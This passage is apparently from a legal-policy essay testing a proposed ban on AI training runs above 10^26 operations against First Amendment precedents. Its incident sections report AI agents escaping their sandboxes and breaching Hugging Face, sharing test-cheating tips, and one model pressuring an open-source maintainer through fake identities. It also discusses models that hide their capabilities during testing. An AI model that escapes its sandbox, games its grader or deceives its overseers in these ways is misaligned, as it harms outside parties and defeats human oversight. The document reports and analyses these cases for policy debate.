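In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Supreme Court said that no governmental interest is more compelling than national security, and *O'Brien* requires only an important interest. But a legislature can describe almost any law as protecting the public, so the Court required more than an asserted interest in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC*, the dispute over a 1992 law that made cable companies carry local television stations.

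Congress feared that cable companies would drop local stations, which competed with them for advertising, and that many stations would then fail. About 40 percent of households had no cable and relied on free broadcasts. In 1994 Justice Kennedy wrote that the government had to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that the law would relieve them "in a direct and material way." The appeals court in *Junger* took its demand for evidence about encryption from this passage. But Kennedy also wrote that legislators often have to forecast events without complete evidence, and that judges should defer to such forecasts if Congress has drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence.

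Only three other justices joined that part of Kennedy's opinion. In 1994 the Court sent the case back rather than uphold the law, because the record did not show that local stations were in serious financial danger. The parties spent another 18 months gathering tens of thousands of pages of evidence. In 1997 the Court upheld the law 5–4, with Kennedy now writing for a majority.

The evidence in the 1997 decision was respectable but not overwhelming. In a federal survey, 280 of 912 stations reported that cable systems had dropped them or refused to carry them. The dissenters wanted more detail about which stations these were and what markets they served. Kennedy replied that this was too much to expect of a legislature. The Court had to decide only whether Congress's conclusion was reasonable and supported by substantial evidence, not whether it was correct. He added that Congress need not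 wait for the whole harm to occur before acting.

That last point would greatly help a government defending the sample ban, because nobody can produce evidence of an AI catastrophe that hasn't happened. But it applies only if the ban is content-neutral. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), California defended a ban on selling violent video games to children by citing studies that linked the games to aggression. The Court applied strict scrutiny because the law was content-based, refused to give California the deference it had given Congress in *Turner*, and counted the uncertainty in the studies against the state.

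### The dancers in Erie

*City of Erie v. Pap's A.M.* (2000) shows how little evidence has sometimes been enough. Erie, Pennsylvania, banned public nudity, so dancers at a club called Kandyland had to wear pasties and a G-string. The city said that nude dancing clubs attracted prostitution and other crime, but it had not studied the clubs in Erie. Writing for four justices, Justice O'Connor applied the *O'Brien* test and thought the city could rely on findings about adult businesses elsewhere and on what council members knew about their own downtown. She admitted that pasties might not reduce crime by much, but said *O'Brien* required only that the ordinance further the city's interest.

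Justice Souter agreed that *O'Brien* was the right test but would have sent the case back for evidence. Nine years earlier, he had voted to uphold a similar Indiana law without requiring evidence, a vote he now attributed to ignorance.

The government would cite *Pap's* but should not rely on it too heavily. O'Connor's reasoning had only four votes, and two years later, in another case about adult businesses, she warned that a city could not get away with "shoddy data or reasoning". *Pap's* also involved adult clubs, which cities had been dealing with for decades. *Turner* is a better guide to the sample ban because there too Congress was predicting what a fairly new industry would do.

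### The breach at Hugging Face

Congress already has a bill to draw on. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could overthrow a government. It would also pause advanced development until a new federal agency has set safety rules, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violators, according to a summary from Sanders' office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The bill defines the forbidden systems by their capabilities rather than by training compute, but a legislature could use its sponsors' evidence to support either kind of ban.

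In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders relied most heavily on a July breach involving more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI. An agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a command line.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in May and June the company was training several research models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and many had no permission to use the internet or contact each other. They found a way to do both through an internal service for installing software, where they left files for other agents to read.

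In July OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on those problems looked for solutions elsewhere. They used leaked credentials and previously unknown security flaws to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. An independent investigation by Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had attacked Hugging Face.

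The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the hidden answers, but they had read online that the grader would also check how they got those answers, which OpenAI's version did not do.

The sponsors complained that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. OpenAI's own timeline is arguably worse, because an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet in late May. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what this meant.

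The agents first got around their restrictions during training, when OpenAI had not released the models and did not intend to. This is the most useful fact for a ban on training, because a law about released products would not have covered these models. OpenAI also found that the agents' unauthorized messages and attempts to probe forbidden systems became more common over a training run that contributed to the main model. The training had rewarded some of the probing.

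But this is better evidence about how OpenAI trained the model than about how much computation it used. The company blamed impossible tasks, missing safeguards and rewards for cheating. It said the main model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another of its models, but gave no number of operations. It also found that adding the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. A developer would cite that figure to argue that the danger comes from careless testing, which Congress could regulate without limiting training.

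The sponsors also said that Anthropic and Meta had acknowledged AI "escaping human control" and hacking into other companies' systems. This poorly describes the incidents Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In four tests, Claude models gained access to real companies' systems after someone had connected the tests to the internet by mistake. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It still blamed the models in part, because it found that Claude tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet and that it was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

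Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a wiki site to share tips for cheating on tests. The sponsors' other example, that people have used AI to create new viruses, is about misuse rather than loss of control. It would support a limit on large training runs only if the models involved were large, and the announcement gives no information about their size.

### A British test and its replay

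The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in the same month. In 122 runs, its researchers asked seven models to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. They deliberately left the internet connected and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of that model's 43 runs were affected, or about one in five.

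In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The model had not broken out of containment, since AISI had given it internet access. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible, but agents also misbehaved in some runs without that mistake.

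A judge might reasonably wonder whether the model thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. AISI (2026) re-examined the incident in October to see how far it stemmed from failures of alignment, in which a model does not reliably act as intended or respect its limits. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute replayed the attack in a simulation. The institute took the summary of its work that Mythos 5 would have been relying on just before it submitted the malicious code, and added statements that the maintainer was a real person or that the internet was real. It then either let the model continue or asked it about the attack.

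After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But it still attacked in every sample the researchers observed, even after 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models they tested often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that attacking would cause real harm.

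These results make it harder to dismiss the July incident as a misunderstanding, but the evidence connecting such behavior to scale is weaker. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 did not attack, although Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly be because it more often suspected that the researchers were testing its alignment. However, AISI said it had once considered open internet access an acceptable risk and had not revisited that decision quickly enough as models became more capable, which supports a link between capability and danger. The government would still need evidence that limiting computation limits capability, which Järviniemi and colleagues did not test.

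### What "low" risk means

A developer challenging the ban would want the court to read METR's reviews of Anthropic's safety claims. METR is a research organization that evaluates AI models and their risks. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low. It had previously called that risk "very low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out.

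Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic had correctly judged the risk of catastrophe to be low. They based their review only on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing.

On its face, this is the best evidence against an urgent ban, but the reviewers' reasons for thinking the risk was low help the government. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

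If people are safe because models have limited capabilities, the danger should grow as models become more capable, unless safeguards also improve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, as a limitation of its analysis, the possibility that models' relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". Together, these points are probably the strongest support Congress could find for limiting the size of training runs. They give it a reason to act while the risk is still low, which *Turner* allows.

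METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) looked separately at the risk that AI would speed up AI research itself. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

It would be hard to put all of METR's reasons before a court. Anthropic shared a lot of internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Congress could subpoena the data and hold hearings on it, which would give the government's lawyers far more evidence than a summary of METR's impressions.

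None of the *Turner* or *Pap's* opinions explains how a judge should treat a small chance of an enormous harm. A 1 percent chance of an accident that kills ten million people amounts to 100,000 expected deaths, and nuclear regulators take much smaller risks seriously. But a frightening enough scenario can seem to justify almost any law. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), four justices weighed the gravity of a Communist revolution, discounted by its improbability, and voted to uphold the convictions of eleven party leaders. The Supreme Court has since protected advocacy of revolution unless it is likely to cause imminent lawless action. A judge has less reason to worry about weighing risks this way when a law doesn't punish ideas. Even so, the July incidents would help the government show that it had some basis for the 1 percent estimate.

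### The developers' own words

The companies most likely to challenge the ban have supplied some of the best evidence for it. OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot" and wrote that its models were becoming capable enough to make "real loss of control" possible. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Anthropic also reported slowing this kind of training to improve safety. The bill's sponsors quoted older promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards.

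A company could not easily say these things in public and then tell a court that the danger is conjecture. It could argue that its warnings supported better security and temporary pauses, which it had adopted voluntarily, and not a criminal ban. That would be a reasonable objection to the remedy Congress chose, but the company would largely be conceding that there is a danger to address.

### The case against the danger

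A developer could point out that AISI found no real-world harm in its incident, and that the damage at Hugging Face was far from catastrophic. All the incidents happened while companies or officials were training or testing models, often with safeguards switched off. Before the July disclosures, CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* had observed that the most worrying behaviour appeared only in deliberately constructed stress tests. The incidents disclosed in July differed in an important way, because the agents affected real companies and people outside the tests.

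Cotra believes that loss of control deserves serious attention, but she calls the science "nascent". Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on an alignment test, it is hard to know whether training made it safer or just taught it to pass. This uncertainty makes it as hard for the government to prove the danger as for a developer to prove that a larger model would be safe.

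Some experts who worry about AI oppose a ban. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, objects in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI is too broad and would guarantee that the United States falls behind. He also thinks the bill focuses too much on hypothetical dangers and too little on current ones, and he quotes the virologist Angela Rasmussen, who would like to "ban banning things based on hypothetical risks". But he accepts that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for years. He mainly objects to the bill's breadth and permanence, and a court would consider breadth under O'Brien's last condition.

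Delay would also do harm. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar hopes AI will lead to medical breakthroughs and that he stressed his bill would not pause every kind of AI. If larger models would have found a cure for some disease a few years sooner, people could die because of the sample ban. This is a serious argument against passing it, but the O'Brien test does not require judges to decide whether a law does more good than harm. A court would consider the lost benefits only to the extent that they showed the ban burdened too much speech.

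In the week the bill came out, President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". He opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. A developer could therefore argue that national security is a reason to train larger models rather than ban them.

That argument has some force, but AI can be dangerous even if countries are racing to build it. Even a government that wants to win needs systems it can rely on. CNAS (2026), a defence think tank, wrote in March that limited capability had been the main obstacle to military AI, and that trust would replace it as models improved.

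### Would the disagreement defeat the ban?

If the ban is content-neutral, disagreement about how dangerous AI is would probably not defeat the government's claim to a substantial interest. In *Turner*, the Court let Congress choose between competing predictions as long as it had substantial evidence for its choice. Congress could cite documented attacks on real companies and people, follow-up experiments by a government institute, and warnings from developers. METR's judgement that the current risk is low would not stop Congress from acting on a reasonable prediction that the risk will increase. A developer would do better to dispute the connection between the evidence and the ban than to argue that AI poses no serious danger.

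The President's statements might still reduce the deference a court gives the ban. In *Holder* and the TikTok case, the Court reviewed national security judgments that Congress and the executive branch shared. If the President signed the ban, his earlier speeches would matter little. If Congress overrode his veto, courts would still owe Congress's predictions the ordinary deference described in *Turner*, but the government would have a weaker claim to extra deference on national security.

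Wang and Lee, in *The Exception That Persists*, argue that judges in the TikTok litigation lowered the evidentiary standard once officials invoked national security, and accepted predictions without concrete proof. They warn against extending that approach to cases without the same exceptional circumstances. Courts would have good reason to heed that warning when reviewing a limit on American companies' computing. But the government has better evidence of dangerous AI behaviour than it had of Chinese manipulation on TikTok, because several of the relevant attacks have already happened.

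The government would find it harder to show that the ban would relieve the danger "in a direct and material way". Foreign developers could keep training larger models, and American developers might find ways to build equally dangerous models with less computation. Trump's boast helps the government on foreign competition, because if American companies are far ahead, stopping them would delay the most capable models at least until others caught up. *Pap's* also suggests that a law can pass this part of the test without solving most of the problem. But if models below the threshold turned out to be just as dangerous, the ban might not relieve the problem at all, however strong the evidence about the July incidents.

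Congress could improve its chances considerably by holding hearings specifically on scale before passing the ban. It could ask developers how much computation they used for the models in the July incidents, and whether their larger models were harder to control. The government can add evidence after someone sues, as it did in *Turner*, but that case went to the Supreme Court twice and the law survived by one vote.

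## Does a limit on compute restrict more than it must?

Even if a court accepts the government's argument about danger, a developer could still win on the last condition in *O'Brien*, which requires that the burden on speech be "no greater than is essential" to the government's interest. After *Ward*, this means that the ban may not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The developer would argue that a compute cap stops harmless models and misses dangerous ones, and that Congress never tried less restrictive rules. Its chances depend partly on the engineering and partly on which Supreme Court precedent the judge follows, because some precedents require more of the government than others.

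### A protester at an air base

In 1972 a protester named Albertini entered Hickam Air Force Base in Hawaii and destroyed secret documents by pouring animal blood on them. The commander ordered him in writing not to return without permission. Nine years later the base held a public open house, and Albertini came back with four friends, who unfurled a banner reading "Carnival of Death" in front of a B-52 bomber. He took photographs and disrupted nothing. A trial judge sentenced him to three months for returning, but an appeals court held that the First Amendment protected his visit.

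In *United States v. Albertini* (1985), Justice O'Connor wrote the 6–3 decision against Albertini. She admitted that keeping him off the base was not "essential" in any absolute sense, since the base could presumably have given him a police chaperone. But she thought the existence of conceivable alternatives was the wrong test. An incidental burden on speech is acceptable as long as the government would achieve a substantial interest less effectively without the rule, a formula the Court later used in *Ward*. O'Connor added that judges should consider a rule's general effect, and that commanders did not have to wait to see whether someone they had barred would behave.

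If large training runs carry any real danger, the sample ban passes this test easily, because there would be more such runs without it. Congress would not have to wait for a catastrophe before acting. But the commander had barred Albertini for something he had done, whereas the ban would apply even to developers who had done nothing wrong. O'Connor also deferred to the armed forces about security on their own base.

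### The painted line

The Supreme Court was much less deferential in *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014). Massachusetts had made it a crime to stand on a public sidewalk within 35 feet of an abortion clinic's entrance. Eleanor McCullen and the other challengers wanted to speak quietly with women on their way in. One challenger estimated that she had about 100 successful conversations before the state created these buffer zones in 2007, and none since.

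The Court accepted that the law was content-neutral and served public safety and access to health care, but struck it down without dissent. No other state had a similar law. Massachusetts said it had tried other approaches, but it could not identify a single prosecution under its existing laws in at least 17 years, and the latest injunctions it cited dated from the 1990s. Its evidence of crowding came mainly from one Boston clinic on Saturday mornings, yet the zones applied to every clinic in the state.

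A police captain had told legislators that fixed zones would make his officers' job much easier. The Supreme Court agreed. "A painted line on the sidewalk is easy to enforce," Chief Justice Roberts wrote, but efficiency is not the First Amendment's main objective. The Court held that the government had to show that measures burdening substantially less speech would fail, not just that fixed zones were more convenient.

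A threshold of 10^26 operations, like the painted line in *McCullen*, is easy to enforce. Its supporters like it largely because officials can apply it without deciding which models are dangerous, but under *McCullen* ease of enforcement is not a sufficient reason.

The government would argue that *McCullen* applies only to its facts. Massachusetts had stopped people from talking on public sidewalks, where courts protect speech most strongly, while the sample ban restricts computing. This distinction is fair but not a complete answer, because the Court said in *Clark* that the O'Brien test differs little from the standard for rules on the time, place and manner of speech.

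A better answer comes from *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), which the Court distinguished in *McCullen*. *Burson* upheld a ban on campaigning within 100 feet of polling places, partly because voter intimidation and election fraud are hard to detect. In *McCullen*, the Court called obstruction outside a clinic "anything but subtle". A model that conceals its capabilities, or behaves well only when it detects signs of a test, seems to pose a problem more like the one in *Burson*. If the government can prove that officials would often miss the danger, it has a reason Massachusetts lacked for adopting a broad preventive rule.

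### What *Paxton* adds

In *Paxton*, the case about age checks on pornographic websites, the U.S. Supreme Court restated the standard in terms that favour the government. The challengers had proposed filtering software and blocking by internet providers as alternatives. The majority was willing to assume that these would work at least as well as age checks, but it still upheld the law. It described intermediate scrutiny as "deferential but not toothless". To show that the standard still rules out some measures, it cited Texas's concession that the state could not demand an affidavit from a visitor's biological parent as proof of age.

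*Paxton* and *McCullen* are hard to reconcile. Under *Paxton*, a law can survive even when the alternatives work better, but under *McCullen*, the government must prove that the alternatives would fail. The size of the burden probably explains most of the difference. In *Paxton*, the justices regarded showing identification as a modest burden, after which an adult could see everything on the site. In *McCullen*, they thought the Massachusetts zones had deprived McCullen of her two main ways of reaching patients.

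On this reading, the sample ban falls between the two cases. Like the buffer zones, it forbids something completely, and no developer can go ahead by satisfying an official. But it forbids a kind of computing, and it affects speech less directly than the restrictions in either case. A judge who thought the lost models mattered a great deal to speakers or readers would follow *McCullen* and ask what else Congress had tried.

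### Why count operations at all?

Heim and Koessler make the classic case for compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Training compute correlates with a model's capabilities and risks, a developer can measure it early, and an outsider can verify the figure. No other measure they considered had all these advantages; capability tests, for instance, can't be run until there is a model to test.

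The European Union relied on the point about timing in its AI Act, which places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers must plan training at that scale and allocate the computation in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. The sample ban would use the same fact to stop a run before it produced anything.

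A large training run is also hard to hide. At the speed assumed earlier, a developer would need about 96,000 H100 chips to perform 10^26 operations in one month. Few buildings can house and power that many, and chipmakers and electricity suppliers would notice.

A fixed number also limits officials' discretion, which matters under the First Amendment. Officials who decide case by case which models are too dangerous can favour their friends, and the judges in Bernstein's encryption case distrusted licensing for that reason. Even Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, who think computing operations are a poor measure, concede that regulators need bright lines. They warn that a qualitative test with many parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation.

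But Heim and Koessler defended thresholds as a first filter for picking out models for closer examination. They called compute an imperfect proxy for risk and wrote that regulators should not use it alone to decide what to do about a model. The sample ban uses compute alone, so a challenger could quote the best-known defence of compute thresholds against it.

### Safe models above the line

The ban covers every run above 10^26 operations, including runs that would produce harmless models. Under *Ward*, the ban is too broad if these runs make up a substantial portion of what it burdens.

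Two Claude models illustrate the problem. In the UK AI Security Institute's replay of its July incident, Mythos 5 kept attacking and Opus 5.5 did not. Anthropic has not published a training compute figure for either model. In a reply on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, guesses that both probably took more than 10^26 operations (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). If so, the sample ban would have prevented the better-behaved model too. The comparison is imperfect because Opus 5.5 more often suspected that it was being tested, but it suggests that how a developer trains a model matters a good deal, even among very large models.

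The government could reply that nobody knows beforehand how a training run will turn out. Most people who drive at 120 miles an hour arrive safely, but a speed limit applies to all of them because every such trip carries some risk. If every large run is risky in the same way, stopping each one serves the government's purpose, even if most would have ended well.

This reply is good as long as developers and regulators cannot tell safe runs from dangerous ones in advance, and it weakens as they get better at doing so. It also requires evidence that the risk rises at around 10^26. Traffic engineers have decades of data on speed and crashes, whereas Congress would have a handful of incidents and very few published figures on the size of the models involved.

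A hard cap could also discourage safety work. Suppose a developer has used 9.9 × 10^25 operations and finds that its model lies to users. Retraining the model to be honest would use more operations and could take the total over the limit. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that developers facing a threshold would stop training early and leave their models more error-prone, biased and harmful. A careful developer could reserve part of its allowance for corrections. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, fine-tuning typically took less than 1 percent of the compute used for pre-training as of 2024. But developers now do much more training in later stages, so the reserve might have to be large.

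### Ways to stay under the line

The ban would also miss some dangerous models. Pistillo and Villalobos describe four techniques that let developers get more capability from less training compute. Each would work at least as well against a ban as against a reporting rule. Their figures are only rough because they come from research published by the end of 2024, most of which was not designed to measure these savings.

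The crudest way to evade a compute limit is to divide the training into stages. If prosecutors had to count each stage separately, a developer could use 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 9 × 10^25 for what it called fine-tuning. Most fine-tuning uses far too little compute for this to matter. Pistillo and Villalobos calculate that about 14.4 percent more training compute is enough to improve a model's general performance by a statistically significant amount, and they would count fine-tuning once it passes 15 percent.

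Distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, is harder to deal with. By one estimate, this and similar kinds of reuse can cut training compute by a factor of up to about ten, although the best saving in one set of experiments was 60 percent. With a tenfold saving, a student model could match a teacher trained with 10^26 operations while using only 10^25. The sample ban forbids training large models but not using them, so a foreign model, or any model that crossed the line before the law took effect, could lawfully serve as a teacher. New York's RAISE Act, a safety law due to take effect in January 2027, addresses this by covering models distilled from those above its threshold.

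A developer can also enlarge an existing model by adding new, untrained weights and training the result. Published savings in compute range from 20 to 76 percent. A developer could therefore stay within a limit of 10^26 operations and build a model that would have taken about 1.3 × 10^26 to 4.2 × 10^26 operations to train from scratch.

The fourth technique moves computation from training to use. A developer can improve a model's answers by letting it work longer on each request, or by having it produce many answers and picking the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation than usual on a request can make up for roughly 100 times less training computation. A model trained with 10^24 operations would ordinarily use about 10^11 on a request. If it used 10^14, it might perform like a model trained with 10^26. The possible reduction in training computation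 is larger in mathematics and programming.

Answering requests this way costs too much for a free chatbot with millions of users. It might suit a criminal gang that wants to break into one bank, or a laboratory that uses AI agents to do research, and the sample ban would not apply to either.

### Six times cheaper every year

Even a developer that never tried to evade the ban would gradually outgrow it. Researchers keep finding better training methods, so the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. If that rate continues, the operations needed to match a model that takes 10^26 today will be:

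10^26 ÷ 6^t, where t is the number of years from now.

| Time from now | Operations for the same performance | H100 chips needed to finish in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | about 96,000 |
| One year | 1.7 × 10^25 | about 16,000 |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | about 2,700 |
| Three years | 4.6 × 10^23 | about 450 |

Within three years, a project that now requires one of the largest data centres would fit in a server room. It would be legal under the sample ban and much harder for an inspector to find. A developer that used its full allowance of 10^26 operations could build a model that would take more than 2 × 10^28 operations with today's methods.

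Sixfold is an average, and the rate for the dangerous abilities may be quite different. Progress could also slow, but there is reason to expect it to speed up, since AI systems now do part of the research that produces these gains.

The ban would still slow developers, because without it they would benefit from larger runs as well as better methods. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest training runs grew at that pace from 10^26 operations while efficiency improved sixfold a year, effective training compute would grow 15-fold a year, or 225-fold in two years. A developer held at 10^26 operations would gain only 36-fold in two years and would need about three years to reach 225-fold.

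On these assumptions, the ban would cause roughly a year of delay over its first two years. In *Albertini*, O'Connor asked whether the government would achieve its aim less effectively without the rule. A year to improve safeguards is a real benefit, and a judge applying her test could uphold the ban on that basis alone. But the government would have to describe its aim as slowing development. If Congress said its aim was to prevent the creation of dangerous models, the same estimate would count against the ban.

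### Most Claude models were already below it

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which puts them below the sample ban's threshold. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the disclosure to Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. These models include some that advanced the frontier, and many took considerably fewer operations. The figures cover the later stages of training as well as pre-training.

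Two years earlier, at the end of 2024, the threshold had looked generous for a different reason, because Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model above 10^26. Observers then assumed the leading models would soon far exceed it, and outside estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a 10^26 threshold can miss quite capable models, and that relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. If he is right, the ban would not have prevented the breach that its supporters would cite first. However, a court would want evidence from OpenAI, because McCandlish also said that Anthropic has no access to other developers' training figures.

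Anthropic's own remedy has been to propose a lower threshold. It called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's transparency law, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he thinks the company trains more efficiently than they do. But Anthropic proposed this threshold for regulation, not for a ban. If Congress set the threshold too low in a disclosure law, some developers would have to do unnecessary paperwork, while the same mistake in the sample ban would prevent them from training their models at all.

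The disclosure does not prove that the strongest models are below the threshold. backslashN called it really bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Nesov was less sure, because Anthropic had said only "most", so Mythos and Fable, its most capable models, may have used more. He thinks whether it is bad news depends on how much computation the more dangerous capabilities require. He guesses that Fable 5 may have taken 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods might reduce that by a factor of three, to right at the threshold. The ban would then only just cover the most capable models for now.

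### A fixed line or a falling one

Congress could respond to better methods by lowering the threshold. To keep stopping models as capable as those produced by today's 10^26-operation runs, it would have to divide the threshold by six every year, reaching 4.6 × 10^23 after three years. It would then be illegal to train the 70-billion-parameter model from the first section, which takes about 10^24 operations and is harmless by present standards.

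A lower limit would restrict many more developers. Pistillo and Villalobos found that, at the end of 2024, fewer than 20 organizations had trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and fewer than 40 had trained one with more than 10^24. They estimated that hundreds of models exceeded 10^23. All these figures must be higher now. Many of the developers newly covered by a lower limit would be universities, small companies and makers of specialized models, and those using older methods would fall far short of frontier performance with the same number of operations. A limit based on the most efficient developer's methods would therefore ban much of the work done by less efficient developers.

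A fixed compute threshold would stop a shrinking share of the dangerous models, but lowering it over time would block more and more harmless ones. Lowering it is harder to defend under intermediate scrutiny, because the Court in *Ward* was concerned with burdens on speech that do not advance the government's goals. A fixed threshold mostly creates gaps, which courts forgive more easily, so a government lawyer might well prefer it even though it does less for safety.

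Arguably, a fixed limit doesn't need to cover models that only match an earlier frontier. A hacking ability that is dangerous when it is new may matter less after companies have used similar models to repair their software. But companies may not have long to make those repairs. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, was only six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

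### The narrower tools a challenger would name

Under *McCullen*, a challenger would want to show that the government had other tools and did not seriously use them. The most obvious tool is testing before release. The European Union treats a model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a possible systemic risk, requires its developer to evaluate it, and lets the developer argue that it is safe. Regulators can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities warrant it. They therefore use compute to decide which developers to question, and can correct the threshold when it covers a safe model or misses a risky one.

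Disclosure laws are milder still. California's applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. New York's law is similar. Anthropic has voluntarily gone somewhat further. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates its compute. The company also plans to let outside evaluators work inside it with access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

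Some proposals would slow development without limiting the size of any run. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have companies log everything they do with their chips and publish the totals. In their example, a company cuts the share of its compute used to make models more capable from 66 percent to 20 percent, and uses 51 percent to serve customers. They concede that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but think stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. It isn't obvious that this approach burdens expression less than the sample ban, because it would allow one very large run but restrict research at every scale.

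Security rules would deal most directly with what went wrong at OpenAI. Congress could require developers to isolate training systems, monitor agents, report break-ins quickly and protect finished weights from theft.

The government can also restrict who uses a finished model, as it did in its June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A challenger would cite that order to show that officials can act quickly against a particular model.

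The challenger would probably list voluntary delays last. Anthropic has postponed pre-training its next large model until January 2027. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. These limits would be based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit, including that it does not account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training.

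A judge is unlikely to give voluntary measures much weight. A company can abandon a promise when a competitor pulls ahead, and *McCullen* concerned the tools available to the government. Kaplan's point about loss is still useful to the government, because it shows that other measures have gaps too.

### Harm before release

The government would answer that most of these alternatives come too late. OpenAI's agents were still in training when they first got around their restrictions, so neither a rule requiring tests before release nor a limit on customers would have applied. The public might have learned what had happened through disclosure, but only afterwards. Theft creates a similar problem, because a spy can copy finished weights even if the developer never offers the model to customers.

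The government would add that tests are unreliable. According to METR, model capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. If a model can recognize a test and change its behavior in response, a good result is weak evidence of how it will act later. This makes the case more like *Burson*, where the Court let a state keep campaigners away from polling places because officials would miss much of the voter intimidation.

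These arguments are strong against relying on tests before release, but weaker against security rules, which would apply from the first day of training. The sample ban would forbid a large run even in a sealed facility with no internet connection, and would allow a run just below the limit in a carelessly managed one.

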